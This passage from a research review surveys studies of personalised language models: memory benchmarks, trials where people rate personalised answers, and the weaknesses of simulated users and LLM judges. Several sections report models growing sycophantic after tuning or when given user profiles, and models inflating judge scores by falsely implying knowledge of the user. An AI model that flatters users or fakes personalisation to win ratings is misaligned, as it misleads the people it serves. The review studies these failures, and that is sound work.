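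In *HyperTrace*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a different task with the same personas, predicting each choice from the ones before it. Their method keeps five competing guesses about what the user wants and gives more weight to those that predict the user's choices well. Its accuracy rose from about 22% at the first turn to about 38% after 20 turns. By then the other methods scored between about 26% and 30%, although two of them had started at about 34% and 36%. The HyperTrace method reached 61% on real people's choices in the PRISM dataset, but those were a different kind of choice, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that real people are easier to predict.

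Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of preference, which the original averages don't show. Across all the OpenAI models that Jiang and colleagues tested, it was 48.9% for preferences that fitted a stereotype, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against one. The models evidently relied partly on what people of a given type usually like. They did worst, at 17.5%, when they had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's own. The bookshop confused the two in this way when it took Joan's brother's opinion of the memoir for hers.

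A successor, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), came out in August 2026. It started from more than a million anonymised social media interactions and used GPT-5.5 to build 200 users' posts, messages, chats and calendars around them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 53.4%.

One task was to rank 16 posts, including one that the user engaged with soon afterwards. A model scores 100 for ranking that post first, less for second to fifth place and nothing for a lower place. The best score was 35.3, and a random order would average about 18. The right answer comes from real behaviour, but the source dataset protects privacy by pooling about ten people with similar interests and drawing each user from the pool. A user's next click may therefore come from a different person than the clicks before it.

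### Preferences assigned at random

If a model can raise its score by using stereotypes, a good score doesn't prove it has learned anything about the individual. LLM judges also tend to reward answers merely for being well written. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about her. The judge's rating for personalisation rose from 0.81 to 1.78.

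Their Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark, from May 2026, removes both advantages. It uses ten traits of how people write, such as enthusiasm, and ten traits of answers, such as persuasiveness. The researchers link writing traits to answer traits at random, and the sign of each link is random too. In one run, enthusiastic users want persuasive answers. In another, they may want answers that avoid persuasion, or care only about some other trait. The model never sees the links. If **a** lists a user's writing traits and the matrix **C** contains the links, her preferences are **p** = **Ca**, and an answer earns

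reward = sum over all answer traits of (her preference for the trait × the judge's score for it).

Spohn and colleagues proved that, for any judge, a model that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero and wins half its comparisons. Suppose a model writes persuasively for everybody and the judge always gives it 8 for persuasiveness. Among users who care about this trait, the model gains 8 points with the half who want it and loses 8 with the half who want the opposite, so the average is zero. If the judge is biased and gives 9 instead, the extra point also cancels out.

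The best method tested trains a separate classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from two of her prompts, then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the model's input. With Qwen-3.5-27B, this beat the unpersonalised answer for about 64% of users, leaving out ties (1.79 wins for every loss). Retrieving information about similar users raised the score less than a quarter as much as the classifier method did, and compressing the user's history into a learned vector brought no significant improvement.

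The classifier had learned the links from simulated feedback for 4,000 other users. Without that feedback, no model could infer from their prompts alone what enthusiastic people want in a given run. The benchmark therefore tests a whole learning system. It is a strict test, because real people's writing probably does reveal something about the answers they like.

### Recalling a preference and acting on it

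An assistant that suggests a picnic in a flowering meadow to a user with seasonal allergies may have missed the allergies or registered them without using them. In July 2026, Feng and colleagues tested each preference twice to distinguish these failures. For the allergies, they asked "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" in one session and requested a picnic plan in another. The model passed the second test if a judge found that its plan reflected the allergies better than a plan by the same model without any memory.

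They did this for 1,000 preferences from 50 PersonaMem-v2 personas, using 16 systems. Each preference came in three versions. In the first, the user stated it directly. In the second, the user mentioned something related in passing, as in the email. In the third, the user had a whole conversation about closely related matters without naming the preference. For example, one user described watery eyes at a spring festival and asked for tablets that wouldn't make her sleepy. The table gives the results for two models that had the entire history in their input.

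| How the preference came up | GPT-4o, recalled | GPT-4o, acted on | Gemini 3.1 Flash, recalled | Gemini 3.1 Flash, acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 99.0% | 37.7% | 99.5% | 71.9% |
| Mentioned in passing | 37.2% | 22.7% | 56.1% | 37.6% |
| Implied by a whole conversation | 60.7% | 27.4% | 80.9% | 50.8% |

GPT-4o could repeat almost every stated preference but acted on fewer than two in five. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled, on average across the three versions. The share was lowest for health and therapy, where a failure can do the most harm.

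The two tests don't separate the failures perfectly. Of the preferences that came up in passing, Gemini recalled and acted on about 26%, which is 47.1% of those it recalled. It passed the second test for 37.6% of all the preferences that came up this way, so about 11% seemed to shape its answer even though it couldn't recall them when asked. Some of these passes may be luck, for example when a plan happened to be indoors.

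A separate memory system can make a weak model much better at acting on the preferences it recalls. Given the full history, GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled. With Mem0, which extracts and stores short facts from conversations, it acted on 54.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that Mem0 presents the information in a form that is easier to act on. Other memory systems lost information. GPT-4o-mini recalled 83.7% of directly stated preferences from the full history, but only 52.9% with Zep, which builds a graph of facts over time.

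### From one kind of choice to another

Assistants that book flights or restaurants have to fill in details that users leave out. Someone who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car would probably want an economy seat, even if she has never booked a flight through the assistant. In *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (April 2026), Yoon, Kim and Kim tested whether models can make this kind of inference. They joined existing dialogues into 459 histories, each with a dominant preference such as low cost, and left the relevant detail out of the final request.

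The scores below are out of 100 and are for requests with no other context. The columns show how often the missing detail, such as "economy", had appeared in the history.

| Model and memory | Repeatedly | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full history | 52.7 | 48.1 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5, Mem0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5, PREFINE | 82.3 | 76.2 | 39.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, full history | 65.5 | 52.2 | 14.2 |
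| Claude Haiku 4.5, PREFINE | 79.8 | 75.6 | 29.8 |

PREFINE is the researchers' own method. After each session, a model writes a hypothesis about the user, such as "prefers affordable options", and checks it against everything the user has done so far. If the evidence doesn't support the hypothesis, the model revises it up to five times. Mem0, which had greatly helped GPT-4o-mini with stated preferences, made GPT-5 worse here. A list of past bookings contains no flights, so the model has to generalise from the bookings it does contain.

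The test assumes that people who eat cheaply also fly cheaply. Nineteen people checked which details express a preference for low cost, and mostly agreed, but their agreement doesn't establish this. Some people may save on restaurants to afford a better seat, and an assistant that scored 100 would get their bookings wrong.

### Preferences applied where they don't belong

Carrying a clear preference into a new context can also be a mistake. Someone who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat presumably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax authorities. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models the memories of ten invented users, with five style preferences per user, and had the models write to 39 recipients, such as a loan officer or an insurance agent. Human annotators decided in advance which preferences suited which message and left out cases where reasonable people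 might disagree.

The researchers measured the misapplication rate, which is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied, and the appropriate application rate, which is the share of suitable ones that it applied. A perfect assistant would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The researchers also tried a longer prompt that told the model to use only the preferences that suited the task.

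| Model | Misapplied | Properly applied | Misapplied, with instruction | Properly applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

One loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and a message to an insurance agent was signed "Rambo". Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so memory wasn't the problem.

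Yoon and colleagues conclude from the ten models they tested that models which apply suitable preferences more often also apply unsuitable ones more often, but this is true only of the extremes. Mistral 7B, a small model, had the lowest misapplication rate (38.5%) mainly because it applied few preferences of any kind. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often, yet Gemini 3 Pro misapplied more than twice as many as GPT-5.2. The instruction then removed most of Gemini's errors while lowering its rate of applying suitable preferences by less than four points, so models can evidently be far more selective than they are by default.

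In January 2026, Feng, Gan and colleagues reported in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. They paired everyday requests with preferences and had models decide whether to ignore each preference, consider it or let it determine the answer. The prompt reminded the models to judge whether the preferences applied.

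| | One irrelevant preference, ignored | Three to eight irrelevant preferences, all ignored |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 0% |

All four models did far worse than people. The evidence that greater capability worsens performance is weaker. GPT-5 did badly on both measures, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest of the four, did worst with one preference and best with several. GPT-5.2's relatively low misapplication rate in BenchPreS doesn't fit a simple trend either.

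Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model consider how the user would have worded her request if she had wanted the preference applied. Suppose a user who loves music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help her sleep. Her record alone might suggest a 70% chance that she wants a strong rhythm. But perhaps only 5% of people who wanted that would ask for sleep audio, compared with 60% of those who wanted something calm. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she wants a strong rhythm is then

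(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 16%.

The method improved the models' judgements of intent by about 35% and reduced the severity of their errors by 26%. It also fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant, but this test included only known failures, so it didn't measure how many good answers the method would have made worse.

### Where the decision goes wrong

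A model that misapplies a preference may fail to detect that the preference is unsuitable, may detect this but decide to apply it anyway, or may decide correctly but write a response that doesn't follow the decision. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, September 2026) tested these explanations on open models, using BenchPreS and data from Feng and colleagues.

Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS when asked only for a decision. When asked to write the message, it used nearly all of the preferences it had rejected, and a judge scored its leakage at 9.44 out of 10. Researchers could still read the correct decision from the model's internal activity while it processed the writing task.

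They then asked the models to decide on each preference and then write the message. The decisions got worse, mostly for preferences that the models should have rejected. Ministral-3-8B correctly rejected 84% of these when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to write the message. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model followed a wrong decision more often than it failed to follow a correct one.

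Jang and colleagues explain this as a bias towards applying preferences, and not as a loss of judgement. They give each preference a score,

score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress),

and the model applies the preference if the score is above zero. Suppose a suitable preference scores 3 and an unsuitable one scores −1. If having to write an answer adds 2 to both, the unsuitable one rises to 1 and the model applies it. The scores are still four points apart, so subtracting 2 from each restores the right decisions. The researchers estimated this correction on separate data and found that it reduced leakage while preserving most of the appropriate personalisation. It requires access to the model's probabilities, so a provider could use it but an ordinary user couldn't.

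Asking for the decisions before the message also helped, despite the bias. On BenchPreS, it cut Qwen3.5-27B's leakage from 9.51 to 3.12 without reducing the model's use of suitable preferences. Gemma's leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.83, but its score for using suitable preferences also fell, from 8.23 to 6.81. Ministral-3-8B barely improved, because most of its decisions were wrong.

### Changing how the memory is organised

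Providers can reorganise the memories instead of changing the instructions. Hannoon and colleagues grouped memories under headings. Their best version let a language model add its own headings, such as "family", to a fixed list of eleven, and cut leakage between areas of life by 8.8 percentage points on average. The fixed list alone cut leakage by 5.7 points and made models slightly more likely to miss a relevant memory. Adding a layer of subheadings cut leakage by only 4.2 points. A lot of leakage remained even with the best version. DeepSeek V3.2 improved the most but still leaked in 55% of cases, down from 69%.

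Grouping barely reduced a related failure, in which a model agrees with a false belief because the user's memories suggest that she holds it. The models failed about 95% of those tests with grouped memories and 96.5% without. This is unsurprising, since the belief is usually relevant to the question, and grouping only separates out irrelevant memories.

Compressing the history into a short written memory has less predictable effects. In PersonaMem-v3, one task checks whether a model avoids mentioning a sensitive event, such as a miscarriage, when the conversation doesn't call for it. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 38.0% with the full history and 60.2% with a written memory, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 64%. In a similar task, where personal details would be awkward or the user had asked the model not to use them, the written memory raised Gemini's score from 59.7% to 70.7% but lowered GPT-5.5's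 from 78.5% to 73.2%. The written memory also left out details that users might want later. GPT-5.5 scored 48.8% with the full history and 6.2% with the written memory when asked to find an old post that the user vaguely remembered.

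## Trials in which people judge personalised language models

A real person can dislike an answer that fits every preference she has stated. She may find it too short, not care about one of those preferences that day, or resent being reminded of it. Since September 2025, researchers have run several trials in which people compare personalised answers with ordinary ones. Training a model on people's ratings made its answers more popular, but most of the gain came from preferences that people share. Giving a model a profile or memory of the user has so far made little difference, on average, to how much people like its answers.

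### Four models, judged blind

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to people who had taken part in PRISM, a 2023 study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' answers to their own questions. Each person had given about 46 ratings on average and had written a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

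- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is a small open model from Meta
- the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings
- the same model trained on those ratings with a separate set of vectors for each person
- a generic model, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, that had a description of the person in its prompt.

To tune a model to an individual, the researchers put ten extra vectors in front of each question, where the vectors for ten more words would normally go. The ten vectors for user *i* are a mixture of *K* shared blocks:

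e_i = w_i1 V_1 + w_i2 V_2 + … + w_iK V_K.

Everyone shares the blocks V, and only the weights w differ from person to person, as Joan had her own weights for brevity and warmth when a model scored answers by their features. A few dozen ratings then need to determine only those weights, not ten whole vectors.

Training adjusts the blocks, the weights and the model together. For each pair of answers that a person compared, a margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the answer she preferred:

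m = log [P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)] − log [P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)].

P is the probability that the model in training would write the answer, and P₀ is the original model's probability. If training has doubled the probability of the answer Joan preferred and halved that of the other, m is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers calculate the margin once with her own vectors and once with a generic set, then minimise

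loss = −α log σ(β m_own) − (1 − α) log σ(β m_generic),

where σ is the logistic function, β controls how far the model can drift from the original, and α divides the effort between the two goals. The generic vectors let the system serve people it has no ratings from. The pooled model uses ordinary direct preference optimisation, which has a single margin and no user vectors.

Each participant held conversations on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They typed one opening message, saw the four models' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

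| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

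Random picks would have given each model 25%. Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but the model tuned to the individual did little better than the one tuned on everyone's ratings. The difference between the two was borderline statistically significant for first choices, not significant for final rankings, and about 1.5 points out of 100 for ratings.

One explanation is that people mostly want the same things from an answer. Another is that the pooled model was already partly personalised, because people who ask similar questions often like similar answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants who returned with the same interests and style as in 2023 may have benefited from this partial personalisation even without a personal vector.

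Participants also picked the answer that felt most personalised, and in 79.4% of trials it was the one they liked best. The prompted model came last on this question too, even though it had a description of the person and the pooled and generic models had no information about that individual. How personalised an answer feels is therefore poor evidence of whether the model has information about the user.

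### Longer and more flattering answers

The tuned models' advantage came partly from length. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that someone would choose it by about 1.57. The tuned models' first answers were 49 characters longer than the generic model's, and that difference alone would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The odds were actually 1.46 times as high for the individually tuned model and 1.31 times as high for the pooled one. Length could therefore account for most of the pooled model's advantage in first choices and more than half of the individually tuned model's. It can't explain the small difference between the two tuned models, because their first answers were equally long on average. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for the prompted model's short answers, most of its disadvantage in first choices and rankings also disappeared.

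Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, or more likely to flatter users and avoid disagreeing with them. On a ten-point scale scored by GPT-5.4, sycophancy rose by 0.50 and attempts to build a personal relationship rose by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either. Among otherwise similar answers of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. Specific, concrete content had about twice that effect, and tuning also increased such content. Asking people which answer they like therefore can't show whether a model has learned what they want or learned to please them.

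Ratings may be a smaller cause of sycophancy than this result suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user's claim was valid before counting agreement as a fault. In three large collections of human comparisons, people favoured the more agreeable answer by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Putting a matching user profile directly before the question had a clearer effect, raising the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

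The effect of a profile varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement by 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but caused no significant change in GPT-5.1. A provider can apparently give a model information about users without making it more agreeable.

### What people said, did and found acceptable

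Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model each person wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each model. A provider could log this behaviour without asking users anything. This behaviour matched people's explicit favourites only about 30% to 39% of the time, where chance agreement among four models would be 25%, whereas ratings and stated prices agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time. A longer conversation may mean that someone likes a model, or that they are still trying to get a useful answer from it.

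In a survey after the trial, participants found methods that ask people for their preferences more acceptable (74.2 out of 100 on average) than methods that infer them (52.5). Stating preferences and rating answers scored highest, while inferences from psychological traits or bodily responses scored lowest. Chat history scored in between, as participants thought it useful but felt that it left them with less control.

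The training ratings were two years old, but participants' preferences had probably not changed much. When shown the statements they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made edits, mostly small ones. A greater problem is that participants had rated 2023 models' answers, which the original study limited to 50 words. The trial's models were also small and are now well behind the best available, and the prompts were simple. The prompted model came last, but for these reasons that is weak evidence about the memory features of today's main assistants, which also add text to the prompt.

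### From old chats to a new answer

The prompted model in PRISM-X was given a description of the user. An assistant with memory has to extract a user's traits from old chats, decide which ones matter for a new question, and write an answer that uses them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people check each of these steps separately.

Llama 3.3 70B listed the lasting traits of 47 real users from their logged conversations with chatbots, and of 30 invented users from existing benchmarks. Three annotators then accepted, doubted or rejected each of the 1,983 traits. They found problems with an additional 22% of the traits when the conversations were real, so tests on invented users make extracting traits look easier than it is.

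Overgeneralisations made up 53.9% of the traits that annotators doubted. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that a user "is learning French". Another 20.3% had no support in the text that annotators saw. In 16.1%, the model treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, as when it inferred five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

A small classifier can catch many of these errors. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on the annotators' decisions. It detected 92.6% of the problematic traits, and 59.1% of the traits it flagged were problematic. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions as the annotators, detected 47.9%. With instructions that described the common errors, it detected 97.3%, but more than half of the traits it flagged were not problematic.

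In a test on 250 traits, the researchers had the first model revise the traits that RoBERTa had flagged, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. But the model could satisfy the annotators by deleting a trait or making it vaguer, so this figure doesn't show how much correct information survived.

**Choosing which traits matter.** Annotators and five models then classified 3,969 pairings of a trait with a new request by whether the trait should affect the answer. Each annotator marked about 20% of the pairings as ones where it should, while the models marked between 40% and 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. A provider that checked one model's choices against another's would therefore overestimate how well they match people's choices.

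Training helped here too. Before training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, classed a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, with the explanation that the answer could "connect to creative processes". After the researchers trained it on the annotators' decisions, people agreed with 61.1% of the traits it chose, up from 26.7%. However, the share of relevant traits it found fell from 94.2% to 67.4%.

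In the last step, the models wrote answers using only traits that a majority of annotators had marked as relevant, so a bad choice of traits could not explain a bad answer. Annotators still judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than a generic answer by the same model. On average, personalisation made answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly better and those by Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B slightly worse.

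Annotators made these judgements by imagining what a stranger would want, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The users themselves might have liked a reference that an annotator found odd, or been irritated by one that an annotator found helpful. The researchers also identified users by internet address, which people in a household or office can share, so some profiles may have mixed two people's chats.

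### Answers based on people's own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a trial from October 2026, avoids this weakness and uses much newer models than PRISM-X did. Its 87 participants extracted profiles and recent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, corrected the profiles and added events from the past month. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories in its prompt and one without any. Participants said which answer they would rather receive. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

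| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In the third, people preferred the answer without memories by almost 15 percentage points. With the middle instruction, people tended to prefer answers that used memories when the model was GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) or Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%), but preferred answers without them when it was Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% to 30.7%). This breakdown is less reliable, because no weighted average of the three models' figures matches the overall figures. If it is correct, the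 value of a memory depends heavily on how a model uses it.

Some of the even split also reflects noise in participants' judgements. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

The trial tested whether people like the changes that memory makes to answers, and on average they were about as likely to dislike them as to like them. For each person, the researchers selected the 15 questions out of 100 for which memories had changed the answer most. The trial therefore doesn't measure how often memory helps in everyday use, because it left out the many cases where memory would have made little difference.

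Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether people come to appreciate a personalised assistant over repeated conversations. They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for relationship advice and had them talk to it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person filled in beforehand, and the third had no information about them. The 992 people who finished clearly noticed the personalisation, but they felt no closer to the personalised chatbots than to the unpersonalised one, and rated them no more competent and their answers no more appropriate. Over the five days, people came to find all three chatbots more useful, at about the same rate.

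After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot reported being less inclined to take its advice. On the first day, the chatbot with memory had no stored information about its users, only an instruction to personalise, so their reluctance may have come from the wording of the prompt rather than from the chatbot's information about them. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

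Memory may also affect what users reveal. The number of personal details in people's messages grew faster over the week with the chatbot that had memory, although the average difference between groups was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, a memory feature may give a provider a fuller record of its users even when they don't like the answers any better.

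Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They also chose the topics, and told the models to use what participants had disclosed without speculating further. The trial therefore tested how people react to an assistant that has information about them, rather than how well it infers what they haven't disclosed.

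A better memory system may not make people much more satisfied. *MemUse* (2026) compared seven memory conditions in a working chatbot based on GPT-4.1-mini, using satisfaction ratings from 1,270 sessions. How accurately a system answered direct questions about past conversations was unrelated to how satisfied people were. Satisfaction in every other condition was within 0.06 standard deviations of satisfaction in the one that kept only a summary, and statistical tests ruled out differences larger than 0.25 standard deviations. Because the comparison was with a summary rather than a chatbot without memory, the result mainly suggests that extra memory capacity adds little to satisfaction once an assistant remembers the gist.

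### What users of a research tool complained about

Averages like these don't show what people object to. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) watched 21 computer scientists use MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on scientific papers, in 90-minute sessions. The tool inferred a profile of each person from five papers they had chosen, such as ones they had written or admired. When the person asked a question, the tool suggested ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and then wrote it following the suggestions they had accepted. Participants could edit the profile and the suggestions, and they explained their judgements aloud.

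Participants were satisfied with 73% of the tool's output. The table shows the nine most common complaints, each as a share of all complaints about that kind of output.

| Output | Complaint | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the person's area of research | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something true of some papers to all of the person's work | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a habit of the whole field as the person's own | 12.8% |
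| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Suggestion | Would narrow the report too much | 43.8% |
| Suggestion | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | In the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an accepted suggestion | 22.8% |

The second complaint is overgeneralisation, which Zhang and colleagues also found in ordinary chats. It occurred here even though a researcher's own choice of papers is much better evidence of her interests than a few requests to a chatbot. The third is that profiles present common habits as distinctive. A profile might correctly record that someone lists each paper's contributions, but this doesn't help to tailor a report if everyone in the field does.

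Participants in the main study didn't compare the tool with an ordinary version, so the 73% doesn't measure what personalisation added. Five people did make that comparison in an earlier pilot, and all preferred the personalised reports. However, they accepted personalised and generic suggestions at about the same rate, roughly 60%. When Balepur and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare the two kinds of suggestion for simulated users, it chose the personalised ones more than 90% of the time.

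### Simulated users as substitutes

Real participants are expensive, and researchers in this field rarely use them. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalisation from a leading language-technology conference in 2025 and found only two that had tested a system on the people it was meant for. Most personalisation research therefore relies on the assumption that a simulated user or an LLM judge would give roughly the same verdict as a real person.

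Kirk and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating their whole experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details, statement of preferences and description of their values. In one version, it read the person's four real conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking.

| Method | Named the person's favourite model |
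|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people are with themselves by comparing each person's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same trial. Simulated users scored far lower. However, their combined rankings had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with real participants' combined rankings, and the only error was that one version swapped the two tuned models at the top.

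Both results can be true because individual errors cancel out in an average. A simulator that ignored which person it was simulating, and picked one of the four models at random in proportion to how many people ranked each one first, would reproduce the overall order over many trials. But it would name a given person's favourite only about 26% of the time. A simulated trial can therefore show that one method beats another for most people when the difference is large, but it is much weaker evidence that a method has adapted to any individual. The difference between the two tuned models matters most for personalisation, and it was too small for one of the simulations to get right.

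When GPT-4o simulated the users, it also favoured the model listed first. After its own conversations, it ranked that model best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last best in 7.2%, while the real participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. GPT-4o wrote polished messages, repeated details from the profile and praised the assistant. It tended to raise standard policy debates such as remote work, and avoided subjects that real people brought up, such as abortion.

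These habits changed how the assistant replied. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant's next reply tended to be more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, the reply became less flattering. A provider that tested for sycophancy with simulated users could therefore miss how it builds up with real ones.

GPT-4o is an old model, but other models have the same problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on tasks that an assistant carries out for a user. The simulators were too cooperative, too similar to one another and rarely frustrated, which made the assistants look more successful than they were with people.

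Tests with simulated users can overestimate or underestimate how well assistants do with real users, so a researcher can't correct for the errors by subtracting a fixed amount. On the hardest tasks in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), assistants had a success rate of 0% with simulated users and 30.8% with real ones. On easier tasks, the rate was about 60% with simulated users and 39.0% with real ones.

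### LLM judges as substitutes

LLM judges also overrate personalisation. In the trial with people's own memories, participants with a clear preference chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the same memories, chose it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a model trained to score answers, chose it 81.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with the participants in 58.1% of cases, barely more than the 55.0% it would have achieved by always choosing the answer without memories.

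One cause is that some model judges give higher scores to answers that explicitly mention the user. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning" raised the scores given by several open models but made almost no difference to people's judgements. The models that used such phrases most in their own answers also rewarded them most, although this comparison covered only five models. These results fit the earlier finding by Spohn and colleagues that a model can raise its score by falsely implying that it has information about the user.

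The judges also failed to predict what users of the research tool would complain about. For each kind of error, Balepur and colleagues mixed every output that a participant had disliked with two that the same person had liked, and had four LLM judges classify each output as liked or disliked. The judges had definitions of the errors, examples and the same background material as the participants. None was significantly more accurate than labelling every output as liked, which would be right two-thirds of the time.

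LLM judges predict a person's scores better when they have information about that person's past scores. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 answers that 90 people had scored from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. Ordinary LLM judges' scores correlated with the users' scores at between 0.13 and 0.21. A judge with notes on how the same person had scored answers to other kinds of task reached 0.36. But copying the person's score for the most similar earlier answer reached 0.33, so much of the improvement may come from knowing how generously each person scores.

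The most accurate judge in these trials was trained on the choices of people who compared answers based on their own memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes each pair of answers by 12 features, including length, number of headings and whether an answer makes unjustified assumptions about the user, and uses participants' choices to estimate how much each feature matters. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 clear preferences from people it had not been trained on, about the same rate at which participants repeated their own clear preferences three days later. Without the features that concern memory, it still predicted 67.0% correctly, and the two features with the most weight were headings and length. As in PRISM-X, people's choices depended in large part on how the answer looked on the page.

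## Field experiments that change what a service can see

The people in those trials knew they were judging answers. A provider can also test its model on customers who are using the service as usual. It hides part of the record from the model for a random sample of customers, then compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Talebirad and colleagues called for this comparison.

The sample has to be random because people with long records differ from people with short ones. Suppose the bookshop's account holders buy five books a year and its anonymous visitors buy two. Part of the difference exists because keen readers are more likely to open an account. Suppose the shop then ignores the histories of a random half of its account holders, and they buy 4.6 books a year while the other half still buy five. Apart from chance, the two halves contain equally keen readers, so the histories add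 0.4 books per customer per year. That figure holds for one model in a shop that still has everybody else's records, and would probably be different if the shop lost all its histories at once.

The figure also measures sales, so it counts books that Joan regretted buying the same as books she loved. Clicks can understate how useful the histories are, because a customer who finds the right book at once has less reason to click on others.

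### Alibaba's home page without personal data

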